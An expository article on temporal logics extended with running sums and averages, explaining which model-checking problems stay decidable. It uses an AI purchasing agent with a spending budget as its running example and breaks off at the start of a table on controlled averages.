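# Temporal logics with sums and averages: which long-run requirements can be checked automatically

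## Running totals, temporal logic and undecidability

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. Engineers use it to write requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and software called a model checker checks whether a design meets them. The classical temporal logics, which date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, describe facts that are true or false at each moment. Many requirements also concern quantities that build up, such as money, energy or errors. In *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) added sums and averages to temporal logic and found that some of the resulting logics still have a complete checking procedure, while others cannot have one.

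Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. Its owner might require that every order is eventually confirmed and that net spending (purchases minus refunds) never exceeds the budget. Ordinary temporal logic can express the confirmation requirement because it involves only two facts, "ordered" and "confirmed", and their sequence in time. The budget requirement, however, involves a sum over all purchases and refunds so far.

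Payment standards for AI agents already distinguish limits on single payments from limits on totals. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for payments that AI agents make on behalf of users. In a typical task from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent buys two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for at most $1000, while the user is away. The user approves the constraints beforehand. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the "Amount Range" constraint limits a single payment, so a verifier can check it by looking at that payment alone. The "Budget" constraint limits the total, so the verifier adds the requested amount to the sum of earlier payments and approves the payment only if the new total is at most the maximum.

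Totals matter because small repeated costs add up. A retry loop that spends a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars before an operator notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents built on language models overran their budgets. The cases come from public GitHub issues, so they show that the failure recurs across projects, but not how common it is.

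Keeping a total while the agent runs is easy. In Khan's tests on single agents, a four-line Python counter kept all 30 runs under their cap. It is much harder to show from the agent's design, before it runs, that none of its possible behaviours breaks a requirement. The effort can be worthwhile because a counter that blocks payments at the limit protects the budget but may leave the agent with orders it can no longer pay for, and then the confirmations never arrive. Temporal requirements on AI agents are already in use at run time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), for instance, presents a system that makes an agent's tool calls follow temporal specifications.

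### The example agent

A weighted structure is a finite graph of system states, one of which is the starting state. Each state carries true-or-false labels and rational numbers, and has at least one outgoing move. (Boker and colleagues use the term "quantitative Kripke structure".) A run is an infinite path through the graph from the starting state, and stands for one possible behaviour of the system. The purchasing agent, reduced to its bare bones, is a weighted structure with three states:

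| State | Spend | Error flag | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 0 | 0 | idle, buy |
| buy | +3 | 0 | idle, refund |
| refund | −2 | 1 | idle |

The agent starts in idle. A purchase costs 3 units and a refund returns 2, so a refunded purchase still costs 1. The error flag marks each refund as a sign of a mistake. The state names also serve as true-or-false labels.

For a numeric variable v, the running total Sum(v) at some step is the sum of v over all states from the start of the run up to and including that step. The running average Avg(v) is that total divided by the number of states so far. Both also make sense for a true-or-false label, with true as 1 and false as 0. Here are the values for a run that begins idle, buy, refund, idle, buy, idle:

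| Step | State | Spend | Sum(spend) | Avg(spend) | Avg(error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | buy | +3 | 3 | 3/2 | 0 |
| 2 | refund | −2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | idle | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | buy | +3 | 4 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | idle | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The long-run average is the limit of the running average along the infinite run. If the agent repeats idle, buy, refund forever, its net spending grows by 1 every three steps, so the long-run average is 1/3. If it alternates between idle and buy forever, the long-run average is 3/2.

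Some runs have no such limit. Suppose the agent alternates between phases of idling and phases in which it buys at every second step, and each phase lasts as long as everything before it. The running average then falls to about 1/2 by the end of each idle phase and rises to about 1 by the end of each buying phase, so it never converges. The lim inf or the lim sup can replace the limit for such runs. The lim inf is the limit, as n grows, of the greatest lower bound on the running averages from step n onwards; here it is 1/2. The lim sup uses the least upper bound instead, and here it is 1. The choice between them can decide whether a requirement holds. For example, this run satisfies a cap of 3/4 on long-run average spending under lim inf but violates it under lim sup.

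A long-run average also does not depend on any finite initial part of a run. An agent that uses a million units and then idles for ever has a long-run average of 0, so a cap on the long-run average does not enforce a budget.

### Bounded values and unbounded totals

Numbers in a system cause no difficulty by themselves. The agent's spend takes three values, which two true-or-false labels can tell apart, so "no single payment exceeds 3" can be written as an ordinary temporal requirement. Boker and colleagues set such requirements aside because Boolean variables can encode any numeric variable with a bounded range.

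If the agent keeps buying, the running total grows without bound, so a finite set of states can record it only up to some limit. That is sometimes enough. In the example, the total never drops below 0 because each refund of 2 directly follows a purchase of 3. A monitor for a budget of 10 therefore needs to distinguish only twelve cases: the totals 0 to 10, and "over budget".

This stops working once the total can drift arbitrarily far to the safe side, because the monitor then has to remember how much slack has built up. An agent that also earned money could build up a surplus of any size. Averages have the same effect even in the small example. Require that the running average of the error flag never exceeds 1/4, and let the agent spend its first m steps in idle and then repeat buy, refund, idle. At the k-th refund it has made k errors in m + 3k − 1 steps, and

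k / (m + 3k − 1) ≤ 1/4 exactly when k ≤ m − 1.

So after m idle steps, at most m − 1 refunds are acceptable. A monitor with finitely many states must be in the same state after m idle steps as after n, for some m < n. From that state, it gives the same verdict on n − 1 refunds in both cases. But those refunds are acceptable after n idle steps and a violation after m, so the monitor is wrong in one of the two cases.

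Requirements with accumulation are in general not ω-regular, which means that no finite automaton on infinite sequences recognises exactly the runs that satisfy them. Standard model checking relies on such automata.

Averages and totals are closely related, though, because Avg(v) ≥ c holds at a step exactly when the running total of v − c is at least 0. Boker and colleagues use this to replace every running average with a running total, by adding to the structure a variable whose value in each state is v − c. Most results about running totals therefore carry over to running averages.

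### LTL and CTL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Its formulas combine labels with "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators: X φ (φ holds at the next step), F φ (φ holds now or later), G φ (φ holds from now on) and φ U ψ (ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before then). The requirement on confirmations becomes G(ordered → F confirmed). In the example agent, G(buy → F idle) holds on every run. The formula GF buy, meaning that the agent buys infinitely often, fails on the run that idles forever.

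Computation tree logic, CTL, describes the branching possibilities at each point. Every temporal operator comes with a prefix, E for "on some run from here" or A for "on all runs from here". The combinations that matter most in what follows are these:

- EF φ: some run from here reaches a point where φ holds.
- AG φ: φ holds at every point of every run from here.
- EG φ: some run from here has φ at every point.
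- AF φ: every run from here reaches a point where φ holds.
- E(φ U ψ), or EU for short: some run from here reaches a point where ψ holds, with φ at every point before it.

EX φ means that φ holds at the next step on some path, and AX φ means that it holds at the next step on every path. AG φ is the negation of EF(not φ), and AF φ is the negation of EG(not φ), so a logic with EF and negation also has AG, and one with EG and negation also has AF.

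Temporal logics with accumulation allow comparisons such as Sum(spend) ≤ 10 wherever a label could appear. The budget requirement becomes AG(Sum(spend) ≤ 10), which the example agent violates, since four purchases without a refund bring the total to 12. EG(Sum(spend) ≤ 10) is true because the agent can idle for ever. With totals in the logic, decidability depends on the difference between EF, which concerns one point that some run can reach, and EG, which constrains a run at every point.

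Totals also make the truth of a formula that uses them depend on the whole history, not just the current state. In ordinary CTL, every visit to idle satisfies the same formulas. But EX(buy and Sum(spend) ≤ 10), "the agent can buy next and stay within budget", is true in idle when the total is 7 and false when it is 8. Ordinary algorithms that mark each state with the formulas true there no longer apply, because a finite structure has infinitely many histories.

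### Four problems

Researchers ask four different questions about such requirements, and an answer to one of them does not automatically settle the others.

Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a weighted structure satisfies a formula. A structure satisfies an LTL formula if the formula holds on every run. According to *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (2017), model checking without totals is PSPACE-complete for LTL and in P for CTL. LTL formulas can therefore be checked using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and CTL formulas in polynomial time.

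The satisfiability problem is to decide, given only a formula, whether any run could satisfy it. Solving it can catch contradictory requirements before anyone builds the system. For example, no run can satisfy a formula that requires the average of an error flag to be at least 1/2 at every step and the flag to stay at 0 from some point on, because the average would then fall towards 0.

In a game against an environment, the agent controls some moves and the environment controls the others. Suppose the agent chooses in idle whether to buy, and the merchant chooses in buy whether a refund follows. The question is whether the agent has a strategy (a rule that picks its next move from the history so far) that meets the requirement whatever the merchant does. The agent can keep net spending at or below 10 by stopping after three purchases. It cannot stay within that limit and also buy infinitely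 often, because each purchase costs at least 1 even with a refund. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012) covers games in which several running totals must all stay at or above 0, and mean-payoff games, in which long-run averages decide who wins.

The last problem is comparing two automata. A weighted automaton reads a sequence of symbols and returns a number instead of accepting or rejecting. One automaton might return the amount an agent spends on a sequence of orders, and another the amount its contract allows. The inclusion problem is to decide whether spending is at most the allowance on every sequence. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman point out in *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?* that this amounts to checking whether a system meets its specification.

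### Two-counter machines and reductions

Most of the negative results on these problems go back to one simple device. A two-counter machine is a numbered list of commands that act on two counters, x and y. The counters start at 0 and never become negative. As Almagor and colleagues define the machine, it has five kinds of command: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter, go to a given line, go to one line if a counter is zero and to another if it is not, and halt. The command that depends on whether a counter is zero is the zero test. Boker and colleagues give this example, which moves the contents of x into y:

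1. if x = 0, go to line 5; otherwise go to line 2
2. subtract 1 from x
3. add 1 to y
4. go to line 1
5. halt

With x = 2 and y = 1 (a few extra commands at the top can set these values), the machine goes round the loop twice and halts with x = 0 and y = 3.

A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program. The standard abstract model of a computer, the Turing machine, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Cutting the tape at the reading head gives two stacks of symbols, and each stack can be stored as a number in one counter, with a spare counter to help update it. The resulting four counters a, b, c and d can be stored in a single counter as the number 2^a · 3^b · 5^c · 7^d, with the machine's other counter used as scratch space for multiplying and dividing. The simulation is extremely slow, but this doesn't affect whether the program halts. Alan Turing proved in the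 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide this for every two-counter machine either.

A reduction transfers this result to a logic. It mechanically translates any two-counter machine M into a weighted structure K and a formula φ of the logic, such that K satisfies φ exactly when M never halts. If the logic had a model-checking algorithm, one could determine whether any M halts by translating it into K and φ and running the algorithm. Since the halting problem for two-counter machines is undecidable, no such algorithm can exist.

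Running totals can serve as counters. A state with the value +1 raises a counter, a state with the value −1 lowers it, and the moves of the graph follow the lines of the program. Only the zero test is missing, because the moves available in a weighted structure depend on the current state and not on the total. Boker and colleagues include both outcomes of each test as possible moves and use the formula to rule out runs that take the wrong one. For many of the logics with totals, decidability depends on whether a formula can rule out wrong moves throughout a run.

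### What an undecidability result leaves open

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions. It means that no single algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every structure and every formula of the logic. Particular cases may still be easy. LTL with running totals is undecidable, for example, and it contains the formula

GF buy → FG(Sum(spend) > 10),

which means that if the agent buys infinitely often, its net spending eventually exceeds 10 and stays there. For the example agent a short argument proves it. Every purchase leaves the total at least 1 higher by the time the agent is back in idle, and no later refund can bring the total below that level, because a purchase of 3 comes just before it. After eleven purchases the total is therefore above 10 for good. A verification tool may find arguments of this sort for many systems that people actually build. What cannot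 exist is a tool that handles all of them and never gives up.

Often a program can confirm one of the two answers but not the other. When a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to break a requirement, a program that tries all finite paths in order of length will find any violation that exists. If there is none, the search may never end, and nobody watching it can tell whether a violation is still to come.

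Another way to avoid undecidability is to restrict the logic. Boker and colleagues showed that model checking with running totals stays decidable if the only temporal operators are EF, EX and their duals AG and AX. They proved this by translating the problem into Presburger arithmetic, the decidable theory of addition on the natural numbers.

A fixed finite horizon makes all four problems decidable if the numbers come from a fixed finite list. Suppose only the first N steps count and every value is a whole number between −w and w (multiplying by a common denominator turns fractions into whole numbers). The running total then stays between −wN and wN. One can build a larger structure whose states record the original state, the step number and the current total, and check it with ordinary methods. The average at step N replaces the long-run average, and games and comparisons of automata become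 finite searches.

The drawback of the larger structure is its size. With |S| original states and k numeric variables, it can have up to |S| · N · (2wN + 1)^k states. For the example agent over 1000 steps, tracking only spending gives about 18 million states. Also tracking the number of errors, which can take 1001 values, raises this to about 18 billion. These are upper bounds, and many of the combinations never occur.

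*Bounded Loops* (2026) applies a fixed horizon to loops in which an AI agent repeatedly attempts a task. Each loop has a hard cap on attempts, set in a file that the operator can read before the run, and simple arithmetic on those caps gives a bound on the total work. A fixed horizon suits a job with a natural end, but if a purchasing agent runs for months, a proof about its first 1000 steps doesn't cover the steps after that.

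## Running totals in LTL and CTL

Without a fixed horizon, adding running totals to LTL or CTL makes model checking undecidable. Boker and colleagues proved this by turning any two-counter machine into a weighted structure with two numeric variables that take only the values −1, 0 and 1. The formula they check on that structure has a single temporal operator and is the same for every machine, so the problem is undecidable even with small numbers and a simple formula.

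### Averages, combinations and comparisons

The logics allow richer assertions than Sum(v) ≥ c. A formula may compare linear expressions in running totals, as in Sum(v) ≥ 2·Sum(u) + 5, or linear expressions in running averages. All of these reduce to the form Sum(v) ≥ c if one may add numeric variables to the structure:

- For Sum(v) + Sum(u) or Sum(v) − Sum(u), add a variable w whose value in each state is v + u or v − u, and write Sum(w).
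- For Sum(v) ≥ Sum(u), let w be v − u and write Sum(w) ≥ 0.
- For Avg(v) ≥ Avg(u), write Sum(v) ≥ Sum(u), because both averages divide by the same number of steps.
- For Avg(v) ≥ c, let w be v − c and write Sum(w) ≥ 0, as in the previous section.

Suppose the purchasing agent must always have made at least twice as many purchases as refunds. The assertion is Sum(buy) ≥ 2·Sum(refund). With a new variable w that is +1 in buy, −2 in refund and 0 in idle, it becomes Sum(w) ≥ 0. If the agent refunds its first purchase, w totals −1 after the refund and the requirement fails.

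The translation does not change the structure's states or moves, so every formula keeps its truth value at every point of every run. Sum(v) = 0 can be written as Sum(v) ≥ 0 and Sum(−v) ≥ 0, so equality needs no separate treatment. Because Avg(v) ≥ 0 holds exactly when Sum(v) ≥ 0 does, an undecidability proof that uses totals also works for averages.

The logics exclude comparisons between a total and an average. After n states, Avg(u) is Sum(u)/n, so Sum(v) ≥ Avg(u) would mean n·Sum(v) ≥ Sum(u). Both n and Sum(v) change along the run, and no new variable with a fixed value in each state can express their product.

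### From program lines to states

Take the five-line machine from the previous section, which moves the contents of counter x into counter y. In the weighted structure, a variable u stands for changes to x and a variable v for changes to y. Each line becomes a state, and the zero test in line 1 gets two extra states, Z for "x is zero" and P for "x is positive":

| State | u | v | Label | Possible next states |
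|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0 | none | Z, P |
| Z | 0 | 0 | xzero | L5 |
| P | 0 | 0 | xpos | L2 |
| L2 | −1 | 0 | none | L3 |
| L3 | 0 | +1 | none | L4 |
| L4 | 0 | 0 | none | L1 |
| L5 | 0 | 0 | halt | L5 |

A machine that also tests y has similar pairs of states labelled yzero and ypos. The halting state leads back to itself because every run of a weighted structure is infinite.

Unlike the machine's counters, running totals can become negative. Boker and colleagues therefore assume that the machine never subtracts from a counter that is zero. This loses no generality, since a programmer can add a test for zero before every subtraction.

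To start with x = 2 and y = 1, put two states with u = +1 and one state with v = +1 in front of L1. The run that imitates the machine then visits L1 three times:

| Visit to L1 | Sum(u) | Correct next state | What is wrong with the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | P | Z has the label xzero, but the total is 2 |
| 2 | 1 | P | Z has the label xzero, but the total is 1 |
| 3 | 0 | Z | P has the label xpos, but the total is 0 |

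The structure itself allows both moves each time, so a run can go to Z on its first visit and "halt" with 2 still in x, or go to P on its third visit and lower the total of u to −1.

### The formulas with EG and EU

The labels make a wrong move visible in the very next state. Boker and colleagues collect the conditions in one formula, here called Proper:

(xzero → Sum(u) = 0) and (xpos → Sum(u) ≠ 0) and (yzero → Sum(v) = 0) and (ypos → Sum(v) ≠ 0)

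They then use it in two ways:

- EG(Proper and not halt): some run satisfies Proper at every step and never halts.
- E(Proper U halt): some run reaches halt and satisfies Proper at every step before then.

Exactly one run satisfies Proper at every zero test. The machine is deterministic, so runs can differ only at these tests. Up to the first test, the totals equal the machine's counters, so they match only one of the two labels, and only one of the two moves satisfies Proper. After that move the totals still equal the counters, so the same argument applies at every later test. Every other run leaves this path at some test and breaks Proper one step later. Nothing later in the run can make up for this, because G and U require Proper at every step along the way.

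The surviving run satisfies the EG formula if the machine never halts and the EU formula if it halts, so a model-checking algorithm for either formula would solve the halting problem.

For LTL, which requires a formula to hold on every run, the corresponding formula is

G(Proper) → F(halt).

All runs with a wrong move satisfy the formula trivially, because G(Proper) is false on them. The formula therefore holds on the structure exactly when the one remaining run halts.

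This formula uses only five labels (the four in Proper, and halt) and two variables, which do not depend on the machine. Verification is therefore undecidable even for this one LTL formula.

### True-or-false variables are enough

The same problem arises in systems with no numbers at all, if formulas may refer to the fraction of steps at which a label has been true. Boker and colleagues replace u by a label p and v by a label q, and spread each change over two consecutive states:

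| Change to the counter | Truth values of the label |
|---|---|
| −1 | false, false |
| 0 | true, false |
| +1 | true, true |

A pair that stands for 0 contains one true value, a pair for +1 contains one more and a pair for −1 one fewer. After n pairs, p has therefore been true n + Sum(u) times in 2n steps, which gives

Avg(p) = 1/2 + Sum(u)/(2n).

So the average is 1/2 when the counter is zero. In Proper, Avg(p) = 1/2 replaces Sum(u) = 0, and Avg(q) = 1/2 replaces Sum(v) = 0.

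The tests have to come at the end of a pair. In the example, p can be true at L1, the first half of a pair, and false at Z or P, the second half. If the machine again starts with x = 2 and y = 1, the averages of p at its three tests are 6/8, 9/16 and 12/24. Only the last equals 1/2, which matches the counter values 2, 1 and 0.

### Which logics become undecidable

The theorem covers every temporal logic that can express EG or EU, or their negations. Boker and colleagues list these:

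- LTL and CTL;
- CTL*, which contains both of them;
- RTL, a restricted linear-time logic;
- UB, an older branching-time logic, and its fragment EG;
- STL, a logic from a textbook manuscript by Alur and Henzinger (not signal temporal logic, which has the same abbreviation).

Replacing "until" with a related operator does not help. "Weak until", for example, does not require the awaited event to happen, so "φ weakly until false" means that φ holds for ever, which is G φ. The operator AF is also affected, because AF φ is equivalent to ¬EG ¬φ.

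The logic built on EF and EX is the only standard temporal logic that remains decidable with running totals. Boker and colleagues left open whether it stays decidable with two less common operators, "on some run, φ holds from some point on" and "on some run, φ holds infinitely often".

### Limits, assumptions and goals

A person writing requirements needs to know which uses of a total cause the trouble. Suppose an agent keeps two ledgers, x and y, and sometimes declares that a ledger is balanced (its total is 0) or open (its total is not 0). Proper then means that any declaration the agent makes at the current step is true. It can appear in a requirement in several ways:

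| Requirement | Formula | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Every declaration is true | AG(Proper) | decidable |
| If every declaration is true, the agent eventually closes its books | G(Proper) → F(closed) | undecidable |
| Every run eventually reaches a point where the books are closed or a declaration is false | AF(closed or not Proper) | undecidable |

AG(Proper) fails exactly when EF(not Proper) holds, that is, when some finite path ends in a false declaration. Checking that declaration requires only the totals at the end of the path, so the question belongs to the decidable EF logic. The same is true of the purchasing agent's requirement that "the total stays within the limit at every step of every run", which is AG(Sum(spend) ≤ 10). On a structure built from a counter machine, AG(Proper) also doesn't show whether the machine halts. It fails either way at the first test that a run can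 reach, because a wrong move is always available there.

When used as an assumption, Proper instead excludes every run with a false declaration. The remaining runs behave as if the structure could test its own totals for zero, so the requirement has to be checked on a system as powerful as a two-counter machine. The formula with AF is the negation of EG(Proper and not closed), so requiring every run to reach a goal leads to the same problem. Finding a violation requires finding an infinite run whose totals meet their conditions at every step.

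A requirement can assume limits on one or more totals and still be decidable, as long as each limit applies at every step. An example is "If net spending never exceeds 10, every order is eventually confirmed". The unused part of each limit acts as a counter that must not drop below 0, and the system never tests whether it equals 0. Such systems are equivalent to Petri nets, a classical model of concurrent processes, and LTL requirements on their labels are decidable. Simple goals such as AF(Sum(spend) > 10) are also decidable. This one fails exactly when some run's total stays at or below 10 for ever.

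A zero test is possible again when a limit applies only in certain states. If a balance may never be negative and may not be above 0 at an audit, it must be exactly 0 at every audit. Assuming these limits on two balances is enough to encode a two-counter machine.

Search can still confirm that every run reaches a goal. If every run does, there is a number N such that all runs reach the goal within N steps, because each state has only finitely many next states. A program that explores all paths to increasing depth will therefore confirm this by depth N. If some run never reaches the goal, the program may never stop.

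One can also try to prove the stronger requirement that AG(Proper) and AF(closed) both hold. Each is decidable, and together they imply that the agent closes its books whenever its declarations are true. If either fails, though, the original requirement may still hold.

### A single running total

The reduction needs two counters, and Boker and colleagues left open whether model checking is decidable with a single numeric variable. Research on one-counter systems shows that it is, for both LTL and CTL, when formulas compare one total with constants.

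The result for LTL follows from *The Effects of Bounding Syntactic Resources on Presburger LTL* (Demri and Gascon, 2009). The paper studies a version of LTL whose formulas can compare an integer counter with constants, and can compare the counter's next value with its current value plus a constant. With one counter and any number of true-or-false labels, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL.

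A weighted structure with one numeric variable fits into this logic. Multiply all values by a common denominator and give each state its own label. Then write a formula with these conditions:

- The run begins in the starting state, and the counter has that state's value.
- At each step, exactly one state label is true.
- If the current state is s, the next state is some t to which s has a move, and the counter changes by the value of t.

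The counter now holds the running total. The structure violates an LTL requirement exactly when this description and the negation of the requirement are satisfiable together, which Demri and Gascon's procedure can decide. Their proof relies on a bound on run length for automata with one counter. If such an automaton has an accepting infinite run, short finite runs are enough to show that one exists. The search can therefore be limited to short runs, even though the counter has no upper limit.

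One-counter processes are finite graphs with a counter that never drops below 0. Göller and Lohrey (2009), in *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes*, showed that checking CTL formulas on them is PSPACE-complete. The problem remains PSPACE-hard for some fixed process, and also for some fixed formula.

CTL formulas on these processes can refer only to the states of the graph, so a comparison such as Sum(v) ≥ c needs an extra construction, which adds to each state a side path that lowers the counter c times. A run can complete this path exactly when the counter is at least c, and a CTL formula can express that such a run exists. The other temporal operators have to ignore the side paths. For negative totals, a second copy of the states can store how far the total is below 0.

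The complexity of checking also depends on how one writes the numbers. A payment of 1999 cents takes four digits to write but 1999 steps for a counter that moves by 1. Göller, Haase and colleagues allowed steps of any size, written in binary, in *Model Checking Succinct and Parametric One-Counter Automata*. Checking LTL stays PSPACE-complete, while CTL becomes EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in the size of the input. By contrast, CTL is the easier of the two on finite graphs without counters. If some step sizes are unknown and the requirement must hold for all their possible values, CTL becomes undecidable, whereas LTL remains decidable.

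These results cover one running total, but some requirements on a single variable lead to two. For example, "the error rate always stays between 1/8 and 1/4" uses only the error flag, but translating it into sums creates two variables, error − 1/8 and 1/4 − error. Combining an assertion about Sum(v) with one about Avg(v) also leads to two totals.

Demri and Gascon found their logic to be "highly undecidable" with two counters. This is worse than the halting problem, where a search can at least confirm that a machine halts. For their logic, no search can be relied on to confirm either answer. The difficulty comes from the question of whether a two-counter machine with free choices has a run that returns to a certain line infinitely often. LTL with two running totals can also express this by combining G(Proper) with GF.

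### A similar border in continuous time

The same kind of condition causes undecidability in a model with no program lines or discrete steps. A constant-rate multi-mode system has several real-valued quantities, such as temperatures or battery levels, and a finite set of modes. Each mode changes every quantity at a fixed rate, and a controller can switch between modes at any time. *Verifying linear temporal specifications of constant-rate multi-mode systems* (Blondin, Offtermatt and Sansfaçon-Buchanan, 2023) studies the problem of deciding whether such a system has an infinite execution that satisfies a given LTL formula. Each basic assertion in the formula is that the quantities lie in a certain zone, a bounded region defined by linear inequalities.

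Blondin and colleagues classified all 56 fragments that result from allowing or forbidding F, G, U ("until"), "and", "or" and "not", with at least one temporal operator. Each is P-complete, NP-complete or undecidable. The problem is NP-complete for formulas with F, G and "and", while the requirement that the system stay in one safe zone forever can be checked in polynomial time. Allowing U alone makes the problem undecidable, as does allowing G together with "or".

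The proof again simulates zero tests. Blondin and colleagues use three modes for each move of a counter system, one to request the move, one to carry it out and one to release control. The formula confines the execution to a chain of zones. When the move includes a zero test, one of these zones contains only points where the counter is 0. "Always in one of these zones" is G applied to an "or", and Proper has the same form, because "xzero → Sum(u) = 0" means "not xzero, or Sum(u) = 0".

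## Running totals tested at a reachable point

Three purchases and one refund cost the example agent 7 units in any order. If a formula tests a total only at a point some run can reach, whether the test succeeds therefore depends on how often each move occurs before that point, not on the order of the moves. This is why model checking with running totals is decidable for the EF logic, whose only temporal operators are EX, EF and their duals AX and AG. Formulas may combine these operators with "and", "or" and "not" and nest them to any depth, but adding EG or EU makes the problem undecidable.

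Boker and colleagues illustrate the logic with a system that has a label p, true whenever the output is correct, and a numeric variable v for gains and losses of energy. The requirement is

AG(Avg(p) ≥ 0.95 and Sum(v) ≥ 0).

It means that at every step of every run, at least 95% of the outputs so far are correct and the energy level is not negative. As a running total, the first condition adds 0.05 for each correct output and subtracts 0.95 for each error, so 19 correct outputs offset one error. An error in any of the first 19 outputs therefore violates the condition, however reliable the system becomes later.

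The requirement fails exactly when some finite path ends with one of the two totals below 0. There are infinitely many finite paths, so the decision procedure works with the number of times a path uses each edge (a move in the graph).

### Counting edges

The first step moves the numbers from the states to the edges that lead into them. An extra state, start, gives the agent's first state an incoming edge too. The purchasing agent then has six edges, each with a count:

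| Edge | Count | Spend |
|---|---|---|
| start → idle | s | 0 |
| idle → idle | i | 0 |
| idle → buy | b | +3 |
| buy → idle | k | 0 |
| buy → refund | r | −2 |
| refund → idle | d | 0 |

Net spending at the end of a path is 3b − 2r. The counts of a real path also have to balance. A path enters each state as often as it leaves it, except that it leaves its first state once more than it enters it, and enters its last state once more than it leaves it. (If the path ends where it began, every state balances.) Kirchhoff's law for electric currents has the same form. For a path from start to idle, the equations are:

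- start: s = 1
- buy: b = k + r
- refund: r = d
- idle: s + i + k + d = i + b + 1

To check whether the agent can reach a net spending of exactly 7, we add the equation 3b − 2r = 7. The equation for buy implies r ≤ b, which leaves three possibilities: 3 purchases with 1 refund, 5 with 4, or 7 with 7. The first gives s = 1, i = 0, b = 3, k = 2, r = 1 and d = 1. On one path with these counts, the agent makes two ordinary purchases, then a third with a refund, and ends in idle.

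The claim that spending never exceeds 100 is written AG(Sum(spend) ≤ 100). It is violated if the agent can reach a point where 3b − 2r > 100, where b is the number of purchases and r the number of refunds. The agent can do this by repeating the loop between idle and buy, since 34 purchases without a refund bring the total to 102.

The same equations can also prove that a requirement holds. A violation of AG(Sum(spend) ≥ 0) would need 3b < 2r. Since r ≤ b on every path, no path of any length violates the requirement, which a search through longer and longer paths could never prove.

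### From counts back to a path

Balanced counts do not always describe a path. Suppose the agent has another state, bulk, which costs 50 per step and has an edge from idle, an edge back to idle and a self-loop. If the self-loop has count 2 and the other two edges have count 0, bulk balances. But the agent never reaches bulk, so the formula would include 100 units of spending that belong to no path.

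The formula must therefore also require that the used edges connect to the first state. In 2011, Boker and colleagues did this by listing every set of edges for which some path uses exactly that set. Their formula requires that, for at least one of these sets, every edge in the set has a count of at least 1 and every other edge has a count of 0. A graph can have exponentially many such sets. The 2014 journal version of their paper instead uses a known formula whose length grows linearly with the number of edges.

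One way to keep the formula short is to number the visited states. The first state gets 0, and every other visited state must have a used incoming edge from a state with a lower number. A group of states cut off from the start cannot meet this condition, because the state with the lowest number in the group has no such edge. In the example, bulk would need a number lower than its own.

Once the counts balance and the edges connect, a path with exactly those counts always exists. Boker and colleagues prove this by constructing it:

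1. Begin at the first state and follow any edge that still has uses left, crossing off one use each time. Continue until no outgoing edge has any left. This can only happen at the intended last state, since at every other state each entry leaves an unused exit.
2. If some edges still have uses left, find a state on the path with such an outgoing edge. There is one because the used edges connect to the start.
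3. Walk from that state in the same way. The remaining counts balance everywhere, so the walk gets stuck only when it is back where it began. Insert this loop into the path, and repeat until nothing is left.

Suppose the path enters bulk once, takes the edge from bulk to itself twice, and returns to idle. The first walk may go straight from idle to bulk and back, omitting both uses of that edge. The third step then inserts them at the visit to bulk.

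This construction works because a low total never blocks a move in a weighted structure. In a Petri net, a move needs enough tokens at the moment it happens, so even if the counts balance, there may be no order in which the moves are possible. According to *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024), model checking for a Petri-net version of the EF logic is undecidable in general, but decidable when an algorithm can describe the net's reachable token counts with a formula of Presburger arithmetic.

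### Nested operators

With one EF operator, the translation produces the statement "there are counts that satisfy these equations". A nested EF adds a second set of counts for the continuation of the path. Take the requirement that whenever the agent is over a budget of 10, it can still get back within it:

AG(Sum(spend) > 10 → EF(Sum(spend) ≤ 10)).

A violation consists of a path over budget that has no continuation back within it. With b and r for the first path and b′ and r′ for the continuation, the translation is:

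- there are counts of a path from start to some state t, with 3b − 2r > 10, such that
- there are no counts of a path from t with 3(b + b′) − 2(r + r′) ≤ 10.

The second line adds the two sets of counts because a running total always includes everything since the start of the run.

The agent violates this requirement. After four purchases it can be in the idle state with a total of 12. Every later refund follows a new and larger purchase, so the total never drops below 12 again. If the first path instead stops in the buy state with the same total, a refund can still reduce the total to 10. The continuation must therefore begin in the state where the first path ends.

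The other parts of the logic are simple to translate. A label depends only on the state at the end of the path, and EX φ translates like EF φ, with the extra condition that the new counts add up to 1.

The result is a sentence of Presburger arithmetic, which contains only natural numbers, addition, comparisons, and the quantifiers "there is" and "for all". A product such as 3b is allowed because it abbreviates b + b + b. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that this theory is decidable. A standard method removes the quantifiers one at a time. For example, "there is an x with y = x + x" becomes "y is even". When no quantifiers remain, the sentence contains only fixed numbers, and a program can evaluate it.

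The procedure also works with fairness conditions, which limit the check to runs that visit certain states infinitely often. Because an EF formula concerns only finite beginnings of runs, Boker and colleagues delete all states from which no fair run is possible and then check the formula as before.

### Controlled accumulation

Some averages count only certain steps. The average time between a request and its grant, for example, is the number of steps spent waiting divided by the number of requests. To express it, Boker and colleagues add an operator for controlled accumulation, written cAvg(u, r₁, v, r₂). Here u and v are numeric variables, with v always positive, and r₁ and r₂ are regular expressions, which are patterns that a finite automaton can recognise. The value at a given step is

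(sum of u over the steps so far whose history matches r₁) / (sum of v over the steps so far whose history matches r₂).

For the average waiting time, u and v are both 1. The pattern r₁ matches histories that contain a request with no grant since. The pattern r₂ matches histories that end with the first request since the last grant, or since the start of the run, so a second request made while the first is still waiting does not count separately.

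Here is a run with two requests and a cap of 3 on the average wait:

| Step | Event | Waiting steps | Requests | Average wait | Waiting steps − 3 · requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
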